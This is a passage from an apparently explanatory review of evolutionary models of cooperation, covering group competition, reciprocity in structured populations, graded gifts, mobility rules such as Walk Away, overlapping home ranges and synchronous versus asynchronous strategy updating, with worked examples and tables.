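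They also explained that helping succeeds here, but not on Taylor's patches, because when a group splits, the new group replaces one chosen from the whole population, so the extra offspring do not have to displace their own relatives. The result also holds when groups split often. Lehmann and colleagues modelled a population in which all adults die at once and groups produce daughter groups in proportion to their fecundity. Helping then spreads if b/c exceeds about 1 + n/m + 2nμ. With 20 groups of ten and a 5 percent chance of migrating, the threshold is again 2.5.

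The derivation shows that kin selection theory can explain all of Traulsen and Nowak's result. One can still prefer to describe the process in terms of groups, because groups in the model split and die out, which lets cooperation spread. Both descriptions give the same threshold. People also disagree about group selection in human evolution because of a separate question, how often real groups replace each other, which choosing a description doesn't settle.

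### Reciprocity in groups of two to 120

*Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (Murase, Hilbe and Baek, 2022) models players who can respond to each other's behaviour, unlike those in Traulsen and Nowak's model. Each player plays an endlessly repeated game with every other member of their group, using one of 16 strategies that specify a move for every outcome of the previous round. One move in a thousand is an error. Players usually copy successful members of their own group, occasionally copy someone from another group, and even more rarely try a random strategy. Strategies from groups with high payoffs spread because outsiders copy them, but whole groups never replace each other.

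The population always had 120 players, in anything from 60 pairs to a single well-mixed group. With c = 1, the effect of dividing it depended on the benefit:

| Benefit | 60 pairs | One group of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| b = 1.5 | A mixture of ALLD, GRIM, TFT and WSLS | Almost only ALLD and GRIM |
| b = 3 | Mostly ALLD and GRIM, followed by WSLS and TFT | WSLS nearly all the time |
| b = 6 | Full cooperation | Full cooperation |

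GRIM cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round, so two GRIM players stop cooperating after a mistake. Groups therefore increased cooperation at b = 1.5, reduced it at b = 3 and made no difference at b = 6.

At the lowest benefit, groups help because TFT can replace ALLD more easily. A TFT player and an ALLD player who are alone together both earn practically nothing in an endless game, so each is equally likely to copy the other, and TFT takes over the pair with probability 1/2. Because mistakes set off retaliation, two TFT players then cooperate in only half of all rounds and earn 0.25 per round. ALLD pairs earn 0, so players elsewhere copy TFT. A single TFT player therefore has about a 1/2 chance of taking over the whole population. In one group of 120, its chance is only 0.18, because TFT must become more common by luck before TFT players meet often enough to gain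 an advantage.

At b = 3, the problem is keeping WSLS once it is common. Its most dangerous opponent is a strategy that Murase and colleagues call S7, which cooperates only after both players defected. The payoffs per round are:

| | In a pair with each other | In a pair with their own kind |
|---|---|---|
| S7 player | 1.67 | 1 |
| WSLS player | 0.33 | 2 |

In one large group of WSLS players, a lone S7 player earns 1.67 while the others earn 2 with each other, so S7 disappears. In a pair, S7 is compared only with the partner it exploits, so it takes over the pair.

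Competition between pairs favours WSLS, since two WSLS players earn more than two S7 players. But if an S7 player copies WSLS from another pair, its partner exploits it and the pair soon returns to S7. S7 spreads because its lead in earnings within mixed pairs is 1.33, while the lead of WSLS between uniform pairs is only 1. ALLD can then replace S7. WSLS has the larger lead above b = 5. At b = 6, for example, it leads by 2.5 and S7 by 2.33, and WSLS survives.

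Murase and colleagues describe this as a contest between partner strategies, which aim at full mutual cooperation, and rival strategies, which never earn less than the co-player. ALLD, GRIM and TFT are rivals. S7 is not, because ALLD exploits it, but it outperforms WSLS. In a small group, a player can get ahead by lowering a co-player's payoff, as ALLD players did on Nakamaru's ring. Unusually for a rival, TFT can also cooperate with other TFT players, which is why small groups help it against ALLD.

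In another set of simulations, new strategies appeared about as often as players copied outsiders, or somewhat less often. Pairs then cooperated in about half of all rounds, almost regardless of the benefit, whereas a well-mixed population went from hardly any to nearly full cooperation as the benefit rose. ALLD pairs copied TFT, TFT pairs changed to WSLS or ALLC, and mutation brought ALLD or GRIM back into WSLS pairs. This cycle depends on which player in a pair earns more, and the size of the benefit doesn't affect that.

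Van Veelen and colleagues found that assortment always increased cooperation in repeated games. Their players met their own kind more often but did not compete with their partners in particular, so exploiting a partner brought no extra advantage, whereas it does when groups are pairs. Adding more pairs increased cooperation at first and then made little further difference, while the number of groups had little effect when each group had 32 players. *Multilevel selection in multitype populations* likewise finds that adding groups and enlarging them can have contrasting effects on which kinds of interaction selection favours.

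The negative effect at b = 3 may depend on the players' short memory. Strategies that remember more than one round can be "friendly rivals", which cooperate fully with each other but never earn less than any co-player. Once everyone uses such a strategy, no mutant has a better chance of taking over than a neutral one, whatever the group size or the benefit. Whether friendly rivals would evolve in groups is still unknown.

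### When giving is a matter of degree

Players in the prisoner's dilemma either cooperate or defect, but people who share food can give more or less. Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, argue that being able to choose how much to give makes reciprocity much more fragile. In their game, each player has an endowment. The first player gives the second any part of it, and the second then gives something back. Each player receives twice what the other gives. Partners from the same group repeat this 100 times, with new endowments each time. A strategy consists of an opening gift and a rule for responding to the partner's latest gift.

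A player that escalates gives more than it received whenever possible, so two such players soon give everything. A player that de-escalates gives less each time, until giving stops. An ambiguous reciprocator gives more than it received after a small gift but less after a large one, so giving settles somewhere in between.

A small calculation shows how ambiguous players can invade. Let x be the partner's gift as a share of the endowment, and suppose a mutant responds to a full gift with 90 percent of its own endowment. The last column gives the mutant's long-run gain per exchange, where residents gain 1 from each other:

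| Residents give | Mutant gives | Resident's final gift | Mutant's final gift | Mutant gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 + 0.6x | 0.4 + 0.5x | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 0.6 + 0.4x | 0.6 + 0.3x | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.02 |

The residents in the first row reduce their gifts by 60 percent of what the partner holds back. Since a gift gives the recipient twice what the giver loses, a partner who holds back ends up worse off. The residents in the second row reduce theirs by only 40 percent, which is below the critical value of 50 percent, so the mutant does better than they do.

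But both kinds of resident always give everything to each other, so selection barely favours one over the other. A population can therefore drift from the safe rule to the vulnerable one, as a TFT population can drift towards ALLC. In Efferson and colleagues' simulations, ambiguous players then invaded, and de-escalating players replaced them. Ambiguous reciprocity therefore hardly ever lasts, even though it causes the collapse.

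The simulated population had 40 groups of 24, and 8 or 16 members of each group migrated every generation. Without competition between groups, cooperation lasted only if a single number described how players responded to a gift, because this ruled out ambiguous reciprocity. With more flexible rules, cooperative strategies often spread but never persisted. Playing 1,000 times instead of 100, or quadrupling the gifts instead of doubling them, made little difference.

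Efferson and colleagues conclude from this that repetition alone cannot explain the evolution of cooperation. Their simulations support this for graded gifts, but in Nowak's simulations of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, repetition alone led to the maximum payoff in populations of about the same size when new strategies arrived often enough. The conclusion probably depends on whether players can hold back a little, and may also depend on how new strategies arise.

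### What repetition and group competition add to each other

Efferson and colleagues also modelled competition between groups without repeated play. Each individual played once with a member of its own group and once with a member of a paired group, using a separate strategy for each. Paired groups then sometimes competed, and the winner replaced the loser with a descendant group. Similar groups were less likely to compete.

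Cooperation within groups evolved only under a narrow combination of conditions. No more than 8 of the 24 members could migrate, since more migration made the groups too similar. The richer group had to be very likely to win. Migration also had to happen before the game was played. Migrants who left afterwards took their gains from cooperation with them, for example as better health or knowledge, so a cooperative group had less when it competed.

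The timing of migration has the opposite effect when the game is repeated but groups do not compete. If players leave after the game, fewer of those who helped each other later compete with one another to reproduce, which weakens the cancellation Taylor described.

When the simulations combined repetition with group competition, players often evolved to give generously within their group, even where neither mechanism had much effect alone. In many cases, cooperation far exceeded the sum of the two separate effects. Cooperation also evolved in populations that started out completely selfish, with 16 migrants per group, and with players making mistakes.

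Repetition makes escalating reciprocity profitable, because a player who gives less also receives less, but it doesn't stop the slow drift towards rules that ambiguous players can exploit. Competition between groups counters this drift, because groups in which giving has begun to collapse are poorer and tend to lose against groups where it hasn't. Competition therefore only has to remove occasional failures, whereas without repetition it has to outweigh a steady advantage for selfish players. This is why small differences between groups are enough. They made up only about 4 to 7 percent of the total variation in strategies. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Efferson called cooperation based on repetition "a fragile state" that group competition stabilises.

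Players evolved to treat members of other groups differently, making them small opening gifts and returning less than they received. Selection on these strategies was weak because games with outsiders contributed little to reproductive success.

### Competing with the group next door

In Traulsen and Nowak's model, each group competes with every other group in the population. Real groups are more likely to compete with groups nearby, which may be their own descendants. If a cooperative group splits and takes over the next territory, its new neighbour is also cooperative, and neither group has an advantage over the other.

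In *The cancellation effect at the group level*, Akdeniz and van Veelen measured how much this matters. They placed groups of n individuals on a ring. In each step, an individual reproduces within its group, a whole group copies itself, or two individuals from neighbouring groups swap places. Cooperators are less likely to reproduce within their group, but groups with more cooperators are more likely to copy themselves. With local competition, the copy replaces a neighbouring group. With global competition, it can replace any group, and the groups in between shift along to make room.

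Let p/q be the number of individual births for each group birth, r<sub>s</sub> the relatedness between members of the same group, and r<sub>1</sub> the relatedness between members of neighbouring groups. For weak selection and many groups, cooperation succeeds if b/c exceeds

- (p/q) × (n − 1)/n × (1 − r<sub>s</sub>)/[1 + (n − 1)r<sub>s</sub>] with global competition
- (p/q) × (n − 1)/n × (1 − r<sub>s</sub>)/[1 + (n − 1)r<sub>s</sub> − nr<sub>1</sub>] with local competition.

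Here b is the gain in a group's payoff if all its members cooperate instead of none. The term 1 + (n − 1)r<sub>s</sub> counts the members of the cooperator's group, who all benefit when the group is copied. With local competition, the copy destroys a neighbouring group of n individuals, whose relatedness to the cooperator is r<sub>1</sub>, so the term nr<sub>1</sub> makes cooperation less favourable.

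For example, suppose each group has ten members and there are ten individual births for every group birth. If relatedness is 0.3 within groups and 0.2 between neighbouring groups, the threshold is 1.7 with global competition and 3.7 with local competition. The actual difference is somewhat smaller, because local competition also raises relatedness within groups. But Akdeniz and van Veelen proved that with more than three groups, the threshold is always higher under local competition. The difference is largest at intermediate rates of migration and disappears when there is almost no migration or almost complete mixing.

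Whether groups compete globally or mostly with their neighbours affects how to interpret field data. Researchers often measure how much of a species' genetic variation lies between groups and use this to calculate how large the benefit of cooperation must be for cooperation to evolve. The standard calculation assumes that groups compete globally. If they compete mostly with their neighbours, the calculation makes conditions look more favourable to cooperation than they are.

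Efferson and colleagues varied the same factor by moving none, 20 or all 40 of their groups to new places in each generation. A winner next faces the group it has just founded if no group moves, but is more likely to face an uncooperative group if all of them move. Keeping groups in place could greatly reduce cooperation. The combination of repetition and group competition was far more robust to this than group competition alone, and in some conditions it produced high cooperation even when groups never moved.

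### When groups also help their neighbours

In these models, a cooperative group is a stronger competitor. Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, made cooperation harder to evolve by having groups also play a prisoner's dilemma with each other. Their model has 1,000 groups on a ring, each with about 100 individuals. An individual's level of cooperation, from 0 to 1, is fixed for life. A player with level x gets a payoff of 2.5y − x from a partner with level y, so a player who cooperates less always gets a higher payoff. Groups play the same game with their two neighbours, using the average level of their members. There is no reciprocity. Without spatial structure, selection would oppose cooperation both within and between groups.

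Cooperation could nevertheless survive, depending on how groups replaced each other:

| First group chosen from the whole ring | Neighbour chosen | Can cooperation survive? |
|---|---|---|
| High-earning group splits | Random neighbour dies out | No |
| High-earning or random group splits | Lowest-earning neighbour dies out | Yes |
| Low-earning group dies out | Random neighbour splits | No |
| Low-earning or random group dies out | Highest-earning neighbour splits | Yes |

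The important competition is between the two neighbouring groups, where payoffs decide which one dies out or splits. Selection among all groups on the ring is not needed, and in most cases it reduced cooperation. It helped a little when low-earning neighbours died out and selection within groups was relatively strong.

The same pattern holds for individuals playing one-round games on a ring. Akdeniz and van Veelen's local rule, under which a successful group replaces a random neighbour, corresponds to the first row. In both cases, then, this kind of local competition hinders cooperation, although Ispolatov and colleagues found that another kind is essential to it.

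Cooperation also increased when groups split more randomly, because this produced greater differences between groups and so strengthened selection between them. Stronger selection within groups reduced cooperation. On a grid of 50 by 50 groups, with a benefit of 4.5 instead of 2.5, the average level of cooperation was 0.59, and it fell to 0.51 when selection within groups was twice as strong. Cooperation therefore survived in these simulations, but well below its maximum level.

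### Experiments on group membership and group competition

Efferson and colleagues compared their predictions with the behaviour of Ngenika and Perepka people in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea. The two groups live about 30 kilometres apart, and nobody remembered hostilities between them. Two players each received five kina, about half of a high daily wage for informal work. The first could give any whole number of kina to the second, who decided in advance how to respond to each of the six possible gifts. The experimenter doubled all gifts. The players interacted once, anonymously, but each knew which group the other came from.

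First players gave more to members of their own group, with the odds of a larger gift 6.3 times as high as for outsiders. Second players returned more when they received more, whichever group the first player belonged to, but the odds of a larger return were 4.7 times as high within the group. They tended to return more than they received if the first player was from their own group, and less if the first player was from the other group. Only the models that combined repetition and group competition reliably predicted this pattern.

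The match gives some support to the combined model, but it is weaker evidence about evolution than about present behaviour. The experiment did not vary how often people met or whether their groups competed. People may also learn within their own lifetimes to expect more generosity from their group than from strangers. Such learning could produce similar choices without the evolutionary history in the model, and results from two groups cannot distinguish between these explanations.

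Puurtinen and Mappes varied competition between groups in an experiment with 192 Finnish students. Players in groups of four each received 20 units of money and could contribute any amount to a common pool, which the experimenter doubled and divided equally among them. A player who contributed one unit therefore got half a unit back. In a second treatment, pairs of groups also competed after each round. The group with more money received twice the difference between them, and the other group lost the same amount. Competition returned another half unit to the player for each unit contributed, so contributing no longer cost anything.

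Students earned an average of 333 units over ten rounds with group competition and 251 without it. Competition only moved money between groups, so students must have contributed about two-thirds of their money with competition and a quarter without it. Contributions declined over the rounds without competition but stayed nearly constant with it. The computer regrouped the students after every round so that the same people never played together again, which ruled out reciprocity.

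Group competition can therefore increase cooperation among people who don't meet repeatedly. This is consistent with Efferson and colleagues' simulations, in which group competition alone usually failed, because the experiment guaranteed that contributing would help a group win and that its members would receive the winnings immediately. The experiment also made every group's gain another group's loss, whereas a war can leave both sides poorer.

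## The view that movement decides the outcome

In most models of competing groups, migration hinders cooperation because it makes the groups more alike. Movement can also undermine reciprocity, because TFT players deter defection by refusing to help in later rounds, and a defector that has already left avoids this punishment. In the early 1990s, several biologists concluded that movement works against cooperation, but in their models it mainly gave defectors a way to escape. Cooperators could move too in later models, and in many of these movement increased cooperation.

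### Defectors who leave before retaliation

In *The evolution of cooperation in mobile organisms* (1993), Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar studied cooperators who end a partnership as soon as the partner defects. The defector then has to look for another cooperator to exploit. Cooperation does better when this search takes longer (the search time) and when two cooperators stay together longer (the coalition time).

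The donation game shows why. Let S be the search time and T the coalition time, both measured in rounds, and suppose that cooperators search for as long as defectors do when they lose a partner. A cooperator earns b − c for T rounds and then nothing for S rounds. A defector earns b for one round and then nothing for S rounds. Cooperators have the higher average payoff if

(b − c)T/(T + S) > b/(1 + S).

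Solving this for S gives

S > cT/[(b − c)T − b],

provided that T is larger than b/(b − c). Since partners play T = 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, this proviso is the familiar condition w > c/b. It is enough on its own only if a defector never finds another victim. With b = 3 and c = 1, the search must take at least this long:

| Rounds that two cooperators stay together | Rounds of searching needed |
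|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.59 |
| Very many | 0.5 |

If a new partner is available immediately, a defector earns 3 in every round and a cooperator earns 2, however long cooperators stay together.

Lee Dugatkin and David Sloan Wilson had described a defector of this kind in 1991 and called it a rover. In their model, TFT players live on small patches and never move. Rovers go from one TFT player to the next within a patch, and can also travel to another patch, earning nothing on the way. TFT players recognise a rover that has exploited them before, so a patch becomes less profitable the longer the rover stays.

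Suppose a patch has ten TFT players and the rover meets one of them at random each round. With b = 3, it earns 3 from those it has not met before and nothing from the others, so its expected payoff falls by a tenth each round. If travelling takes one round, the rover does best by leaving after four rounds. It then averages 2.06 per round, slightly more than the 2 that TFT players earn from each other. If travelling takes two rounds, the rover can average at most 1.76, which is less than TFT players earn.

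### TFT as a travelling wave

Neither model shows what would happen if everyone could move. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Spatially Heterogeneous Populations*, Ferrière and Michod (1996) point out that only the defectors are mobile in both models, and that both deal with whether established cooperation can survive, not whether it can start. They also object that Axelrod and Hamilton's argument about clusters leaves out local competition, since TFT players near the edge of a cluster compete with the ALLD players exploiting them. Even so, in their first paper on the subject, *Invading wave of cooperation in a spatial iterated prisoner's dilemma* (1995), they found that TFT could start from extreme rarity and take over a mobile population.

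In Ferrière and Michod's model, players live along a line and wander at random in both directions. A strategy's mobility determines how far its players tend to get in a given time. The line is divided into small cells, each with two players who play one round and then move. They play together again if both survive and end up in the same cell. The continuation probability w therefore depends on how far players move, how long they live and how much time passes between rounds, rather than being fixed in advance. A strategy grows at a given place if its players earn more than the average there.

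TFT players cooperate with anyone they did not meet in the previous round. The average payoffs per round are:

| | Against TFT | Against ALLD |
|---|---|---|
| TFT earns | b − c | −(1 − w)c |
| ALLD earns | (1 − w)b | 0 |

Among TFT players, TFT leads by wb − c. Among ALLD players, ALLD leads by (1 − w)c. If both leads are positive, each strategy can resist a few mutants scattered evenly through the population. But if TFT players occupy one stretch of the line and ALLD players the next, the border between them moves, and one strategy advances into the other's territory as a travelling wave. If m is TFT's mobility divided by ALLD's, TFT advances when

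(wb − c)/[(1 − w)c] > m<sup>0.61</sup>.

The exponent approximates a more complicated function. If both strategies are equally mobile, the condition simplifies to b/c > (2 − w)/w, which is also the condition for TFT to have the larger basin of attraction in a well-mixed population. TFT must still start above its invasion barrier to spread in a well-mixed population, whereas on the line a local cluster is enough for it to spread.

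The formula also gives the relative mobility at which TFT fails. With b = 3 and c = 1, and with w held constant, the limits are:

| Continuation probability w | TFT advances if its mobility is below |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.17 times that of ALLD |
| 0.5 | that of ALLD |
| 0.6 | 3.1 times that of ALLD |
| 0.7 | 8.4 times that of ALLD |

When TFT players move faster than defectors, defectors accumulate where the two strategies overlap. As the difference in speed grows, the defectors form what Ferrière and Michod call a "wall", which becomes harder for TFT players to get past.

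Ferrière and Michod also calculated how w changes with mobility, and concluded that TFT can fail by moving too little. They found that TFT can invade only if the defectors are sufficiently mobile and TFT's own mobility is about the same as the defectors' or somewhat higher. This lower limit is puzzling because mobility enters the condition only through m and w. If TFT players slow down, m falls, and w should rise because two players who have just met are more likely to remain in the same cell. Both changes help TFT. The lower limit may result from the paper's method of calculating w, which uses an approximation that becomes less accurate when mobility is close to zero.

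Ferrière and Michod used a simpler model, in which players jump between cells, to explain why movement might help. A TFT player who leaves the cluster is safe if it lands next to another TFT player from the same cluster. For a cluster of 20 cells, the chance of leaving and finding such a partner peaks at about 20 percent when players leave their cell 92 percent of the time. A TFT player and a defector who exploited it may also happen to jump to the same cell, in which case they stay paired and the defector cannot exploit anyone else.

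However, players this mobile rarely meet the same partner twice. By the paper's formula for the simpler model, two players who share a cell do so again in the next round only 2.4 percent of the time. With w that low, TFT cannot resist ALLD unless b is more than 41 times c. The model is therefore better evidence that TFT can tolerate moderate movement than that it benefits from a lot of movement. The wave advances only if players move, but they also have to meet again often enough to retaliate.

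The model assumes that population density stays nearly constant. Vivian Hutson and Glenn Vickers dropped this assumption in a similar model in 1995. They confirmed in simulations that TFT can invade, but also found cases in which it coexisted with ALLD for a long time.

### Leaving defectors behind

Players who move at random leave good partners as readily as bad ones. The psychologist Athena Aktipis wondered whether cooperators would do better if they moved only when someone exploited them. *Principles of cooperation across systems* (Aktipis, 2015) reviews the resulting models, in which players stay with partners who cooperate and leave those who defect, a rule she calls Walk Away.

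In Aktipis's 2004 model, Walk Away players always cooperate. They need no memory of earlier rounds, cannot recognise a defector in advance, and move elsewhere after meeting one. In the simulations, they outperformed TFT and the other strategies. When two Walk Away players met, they stayed together and kept earning the payoff for mutual cooperation. Defectors kept losing their partners, so they spent more time alone, as Aktipis explains on her website.

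Enquist and Leimar's cooperators also leave defectors, and in both models defectors do better only if new partners are easy to find. Yet Enquist and Leimar concluded that mobility restricts cooperation, while Aktipis concluded that mobility can favour it. She attributes the difference partly to the methods and partly to how partnerships end. Enquist and Leimar's pairs separate after a maximum time even if both partners cooperate, whereas hers continue until one partner leaves or something else separates them. In the condition above, this makes T larger in her model. The two models therefore differ less in the effect of leaving than in how long good partnerships last.

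Aktipis extended the rule to groups in *Is cooperation viable in mobile organisms?* (2011). Cooperators invest in a common good, and everyone in the group shares the returns equally. Each individual leaves its group if the proportion of cooperators is below a threshold, then wanders at random until it finds another group. At first, most of the population were defectors moving from place to place. Later, cooperators became more common and formed larger, longer-lasting groups. They outperformed defectors under most conditions, as long as they left groups in which more than half the members defected.

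### What happens when defectors can leave too

Both sides can leave, so the overall effect of leaving is hard to predict. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2024), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, tested this effect with strategies represented as finite automata, like those in van Veelen's earlier simulations. In each round, a strategy could cooperate, defect or end the partnership. Players without a partner were randomly rematched before the next round, and nobody knew how a new partner had behaved before.

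With no search time, a population that cooperates from the first round is not stable. If b = 3, a mutant that defects once with each partner and then leaves earns 3 in every round, while the others earn 2. Players can protect themselves by defecting in the first round with every new partner and cooperating only if the partner stays. If w = 0.9, these players spend a tenth of their rounds starting new partnerships and earn an average of 1.8 per round. A mutant that stays after the first round, defects in the second and then leaves earns only 1.42. The initial defection works like a search time because a defector has to go through it again with each new partner.

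These slow starts waste some opportunities to cooperate, but average cooperation in Graser and colleagues' simulations was still 42 percent higher with the option to leave than without it. This average covers benefits from one to six times the cost and values of w from 0.01 to 0.95. Cooperation was at least as high with the option to leave as without it in every combination they tried.

One reason is that leaving gives cooperation another way to replace defection. Among ALLD players, a mutant that defects and then leaves earns the same as everyone else, so it can become common by chance. Another mutant can then do better by defecting once and cooperating with any partner who stays. Two such players recognise each other because neither has left. This indirect invasion does not require a minimum value of w, unlike the route through players who copy cooperation. Leaving also creates assortment,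 because cooperators stay together while players whose partners have left return to the pool to find new ones.

In Graser and colleagues' model, players can replace a partner without changing location. In a spatial population, a player who moves away from a defector may also have to leave several cooperators. Gibbons, O'Riordan and Griffith (2016) tested this in *Follow Flee* by placing 100 players on a 25-by-25 grid, with at most one player per cell. Each player played with all adjacent players, up to eight, and could then move one step. Walk Away players left whenever any neighbour defected, even if others cooperated.

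When Walk Away competed with random movement, cooperators took over in only 28 percent of the simulations. With Follow Flee, a rule that moves players towards cooperators as well as away from defectors, they took over in 97 percent. In Aktipis's original model, two cooperators could share a cell and play only with each other. Gibbons and colleagues suggest this was important to Walk Away's success. Both rules worked almost every time on a sparsely populated grid but failed on a very crowded one, where cooperators had too little room to get away.

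Majeski, Linden and colleagues (1999), in *Agent Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperative Communities*, found that how readily players move also matters. Their players lived on a 20-by-20 grid and cooperated with a probability that depended on the outcome of the previous round. They moved only if their payoff in the current round was zero or negative, and were more likely to move the lower it was. Stable cooperation developed in 80 percent of simulations with movement and 37 percent of those without it.

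About four in five populations reached a high level of cooperation at some point, whether or not players could move. But populations without movement often fell back into defection, sometimes repeatedly. Majeski and colleagues suggest that movement made networks of cooperators more stable by letting players leave unproductive relationships. When they raised a dissatisfied player's average chance of moving from about 1 percent to 10 percent per round, cooperation never developed, because players no longer stayed near each other long enough to form clusters.

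Defectors may also follow cooperators who leave. In the simulations in *Collective Chasing Behavior between Cooperators and Defectors in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (Ichinose, Saito and Suzuki, 2013), cooperation survived, with defectors continually chasing cooperators. *Mobility and Cooperation* reports similar behaviour in experiments with people. When participants could change groups, the more cooperative ones kept moving away from the less cooperative ones, who tried to enter cooperative groups to benefit from their contributions.

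*Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* reports another experiment, in which letting people move short distances did not seem to increase cooperation. The paper's main explanation is that participants could not make or break each link independently, because one move changed several of their neighbours at once. Walk Away players faced the same difficulty on Gibbons and colleagues' grid.

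### Groups that merge and split

Cooperators may end up together even if nobody notices who cooperates. In *Mobility can promote the evolution of cooperation via emergent self-assortment dynamics*, Joshi, Couzin and colleagues (2017) simulated individuals who move through a two-dimensional space and form groups that constantly merge and split, as many schools of fish and herds of mammals do. In one version the individuals move under their own power, and in the other a turbulent fluid carries them, as it would microbes.

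Each individual inherits whether it cooperates or defects and how strongly it tends to stay close to others, a trait Joshi and colleagues call cohesion. Cohesion lowers an individual's payoff, for example because an animal has to watch its neighbours or a microbe has to produce a sticky substance. A cooperator gives up c, and the other members of its group share the benefit b equally. Individuals play only once, so they cannot reciprocate. Their offspring settle at random, so neighbours are no more closely related than other members of the population.

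Cooperators gain an advantage if they are more cohesive than defectors. For example, suppose half the population cooperates, b = 5 and c = 1. Cohesive individuals join large groups, and the rest stay alone. If 80 percent of cooperators are cohesive but only 40 percent of defectors are, two-thirds of group members cooperate. Leaving aside the cost of cohesion, the average payoffs depend on how many defectors join groups:

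| | 40% of defectors join | 80% of defectors join |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators earn | 1.67 | 1 |
| Defectors earn | 1.33 | 2 |

Within every group, defectors earn more than cooperators. But in the first column, defectors are less likely to be in a group, so cooperators earn more on average. Joshi and colleagues derived the general condition for this, rb > c, where r measures how much more often cooperators are grouped with other cooperators than defectors are.

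This advantage does not last, because cohesive defectors also benefit from the groups and become more common. In the simulations, the cohesion of defectors lagged about one generation behind that of cooperators. A simpler version of the model shows the resulting cycle more clearly. Once everyone is cohesive, cooperators no longer meet each other more often than defectors do, and their numbers fall. Groups with few cooperators then benefit their members less than cohesion harms them, so individuals become solitary again. Eventually a few mutants that are both cooperative and cohesive form new groups, and the cycle starts again.

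Movement is necessary for this process because it brings cohesive individuals together. Cooperation evolved at speeds spanning several orders of magnitude. When individuals moved very slowly or very fast, groups could not form, and cooperation and cohesion were low. The simulations began with a population of solitary defectors, so the process can start cooperation as well as maintain it.

However, Joshi and colleagues set b = 100 and c = 0.1 in some of their main simulations. Since b is a thousand times c, r only has to exceed 0.001. Cooperators became less common as c increased. The model shows that movement can produce assortment without kinship or recognition, but the small amount of assortment needed at these payoffs would do little for cooperation in the running example, where r has to exceed one-third.

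### How overlapping home ranges determine who meets

Many animals use home ranges that overlap with those of others, rather than wandering freely or staying on exclusive territories. The ranges of African wild dog packs, for example, can cover 500 to more than 1,500 square kilometres and overlap by 50 to 80 percent. A network in which each animal plays separately with each neighbour describes such a population poorly, because several animals or packs may arrive at the same place.

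*A general framework for analyzing multiplayer games in networks using territorial interactions* (Broom and Rychtář, 2012) divides the landscape into places and gives each animal a probability of being at each one. If animals move independently, the chance that a particular group meets at a place is the probability that all its members are there, multiplied by the probability that all the other animals are elsewhere.

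In one of their examples, three animals have square home ranges of equal size and spend their time evenly throughout them:

| Part of the landscape | Animal 1 | Animal 2 | Animal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used only by animal 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Used only by animal 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Used only by animal 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Shared by 1 and 3 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Shared by 2 and 3 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Shared by all three | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

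All three animals are together with probability 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64. Animals 1 and 3 meet without animal 2 with probability 1/16 in the area that only they share, and with probability 3/64 in the area that all three share. Counting the meetings of all three, animals 1 and 3 are together 1/8 of the time. Animals 1 and 2 can meet only in the area that all three share, and are together 1/16 of the time.

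These differences affect reciprocity by changing how likely two animals are to meet again. Suppose there is a 15 percent chance in each time step that one of the two dies or leaves for good. After a meeting, animals 1 and 3 have a 41 percent chance of meeting again, but animals 1 and 2 have only a 26 percent chance. With b = 3 and c = 1, TFT needs this chance, w, to be above one-third. Considering each pair separately, reciprocity could work between animals 1 and 3 but not between animals 1 and 2, although both pairs have overlapping ranges.

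Reciprocity is more complicated when three animals meet, because if helping benefits everyone present, an animal that stops helping to punish a defector also harms any cooperator in the group. Ranges can also determine how large groups are. In another of Broom and Rychtář's examples, four animals live around a central one and each spend half their time at its place, while the central animal is at home only a fifth of the time. The outer animals are in slightly larger groups on average, 1.95 compared with 1.8 for the central animal.

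Broom and Rychtář's examples assume that each animal moves independently of the others and of past events, although the general framework allows both kinds of dependence. An animal following the Walk Away rule would visit a place less often after meeting a defector there. The probabilities in the table would then change with the other animals' behaviour instead of being fixed by the landscape.

### Kin and clans on a grid

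In *Effects of Group-based Agents on Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*, de Jong describes a student project at Delft University of Technology that combines movement with group membership. It builds on Joshua Epstein's demographic prisoner's dilemma, in which agents have no memory, cannot tell each other apart, and inherit a strategy of always cooperating or always defecting. They move to random free places on a grid, play with their neighbours and gain or lose wealth. Agents with enough wealth can have offspring nearby, and those that run out die. In Epstein's simulations, zones of cooperators survived even though the agents moved and could not reciprocate.

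De Jong gave the agents a memory of three rounds and the ability to recognise whether another agent belonged to their kin or clan. Kin share remembered ancestors, while clan membership passes from one parent to the offspring. Each agent had separate strategies for members of its group and for outsiders, and these strategies could evolve. The simulations started with 2,500 agents on a 100 by 100 grid and ran for 2,000 rounds.

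The agents evolved to cooperate more within their group and to defect more often against outsiders. The difference was largest when they preferred mates from their own group, and smaller when they chose the wealthiest neighbour. Large kin groups cooperated less than small ones. When agents remembered up to 40 ancestors instead of four, they had more kin but cooperated with them less. De Jong attributes this to large kin groups splitting into local subgroups with different strategies, so that two agents could be kin without having evolved to cooperate with each other.

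The payoffs strongly favoured cooperation. They came from a donation game with b = 11 and c = 1, with 5 subtracted from each payoff so that agents who defected against each other lost wealth. Agents remembered their last three games with kin as a whole, rather than with each relative, so they could punish one relative for what another had done. The agents moved in every simulation, so the simulations did not test whether movement itself helped or hindered cooperation.

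## Does the result depend on how strategies are copied? Simulations and experiments with people

The models so far differ in whether everyone changes strategy at once, whom a player compares itself with, and how often it adopts a less successful strategy. In the one-round game, whether cooperation could succeed depended on whether updating was death-birth or birth-death. Such details also matter on Nowak and May's grid, where players copy their best-scoring neighbour. Several research teams have therefore had people play on virtual grids to find out how they actually choose.

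### Everyone at once or one at a time

Nowak and May's players all change strategy at the same moment. Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, objected that changes in real societies are rarely synchronised. They ran the model both ways on a 99 by 99 grid, starting with one defector among cooperators. Cooperators and defectors formed a changing, symmetrical pattern when all players updated together. When players updated one at a time, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations, and defection also took over from any other starting position with at least one defector.

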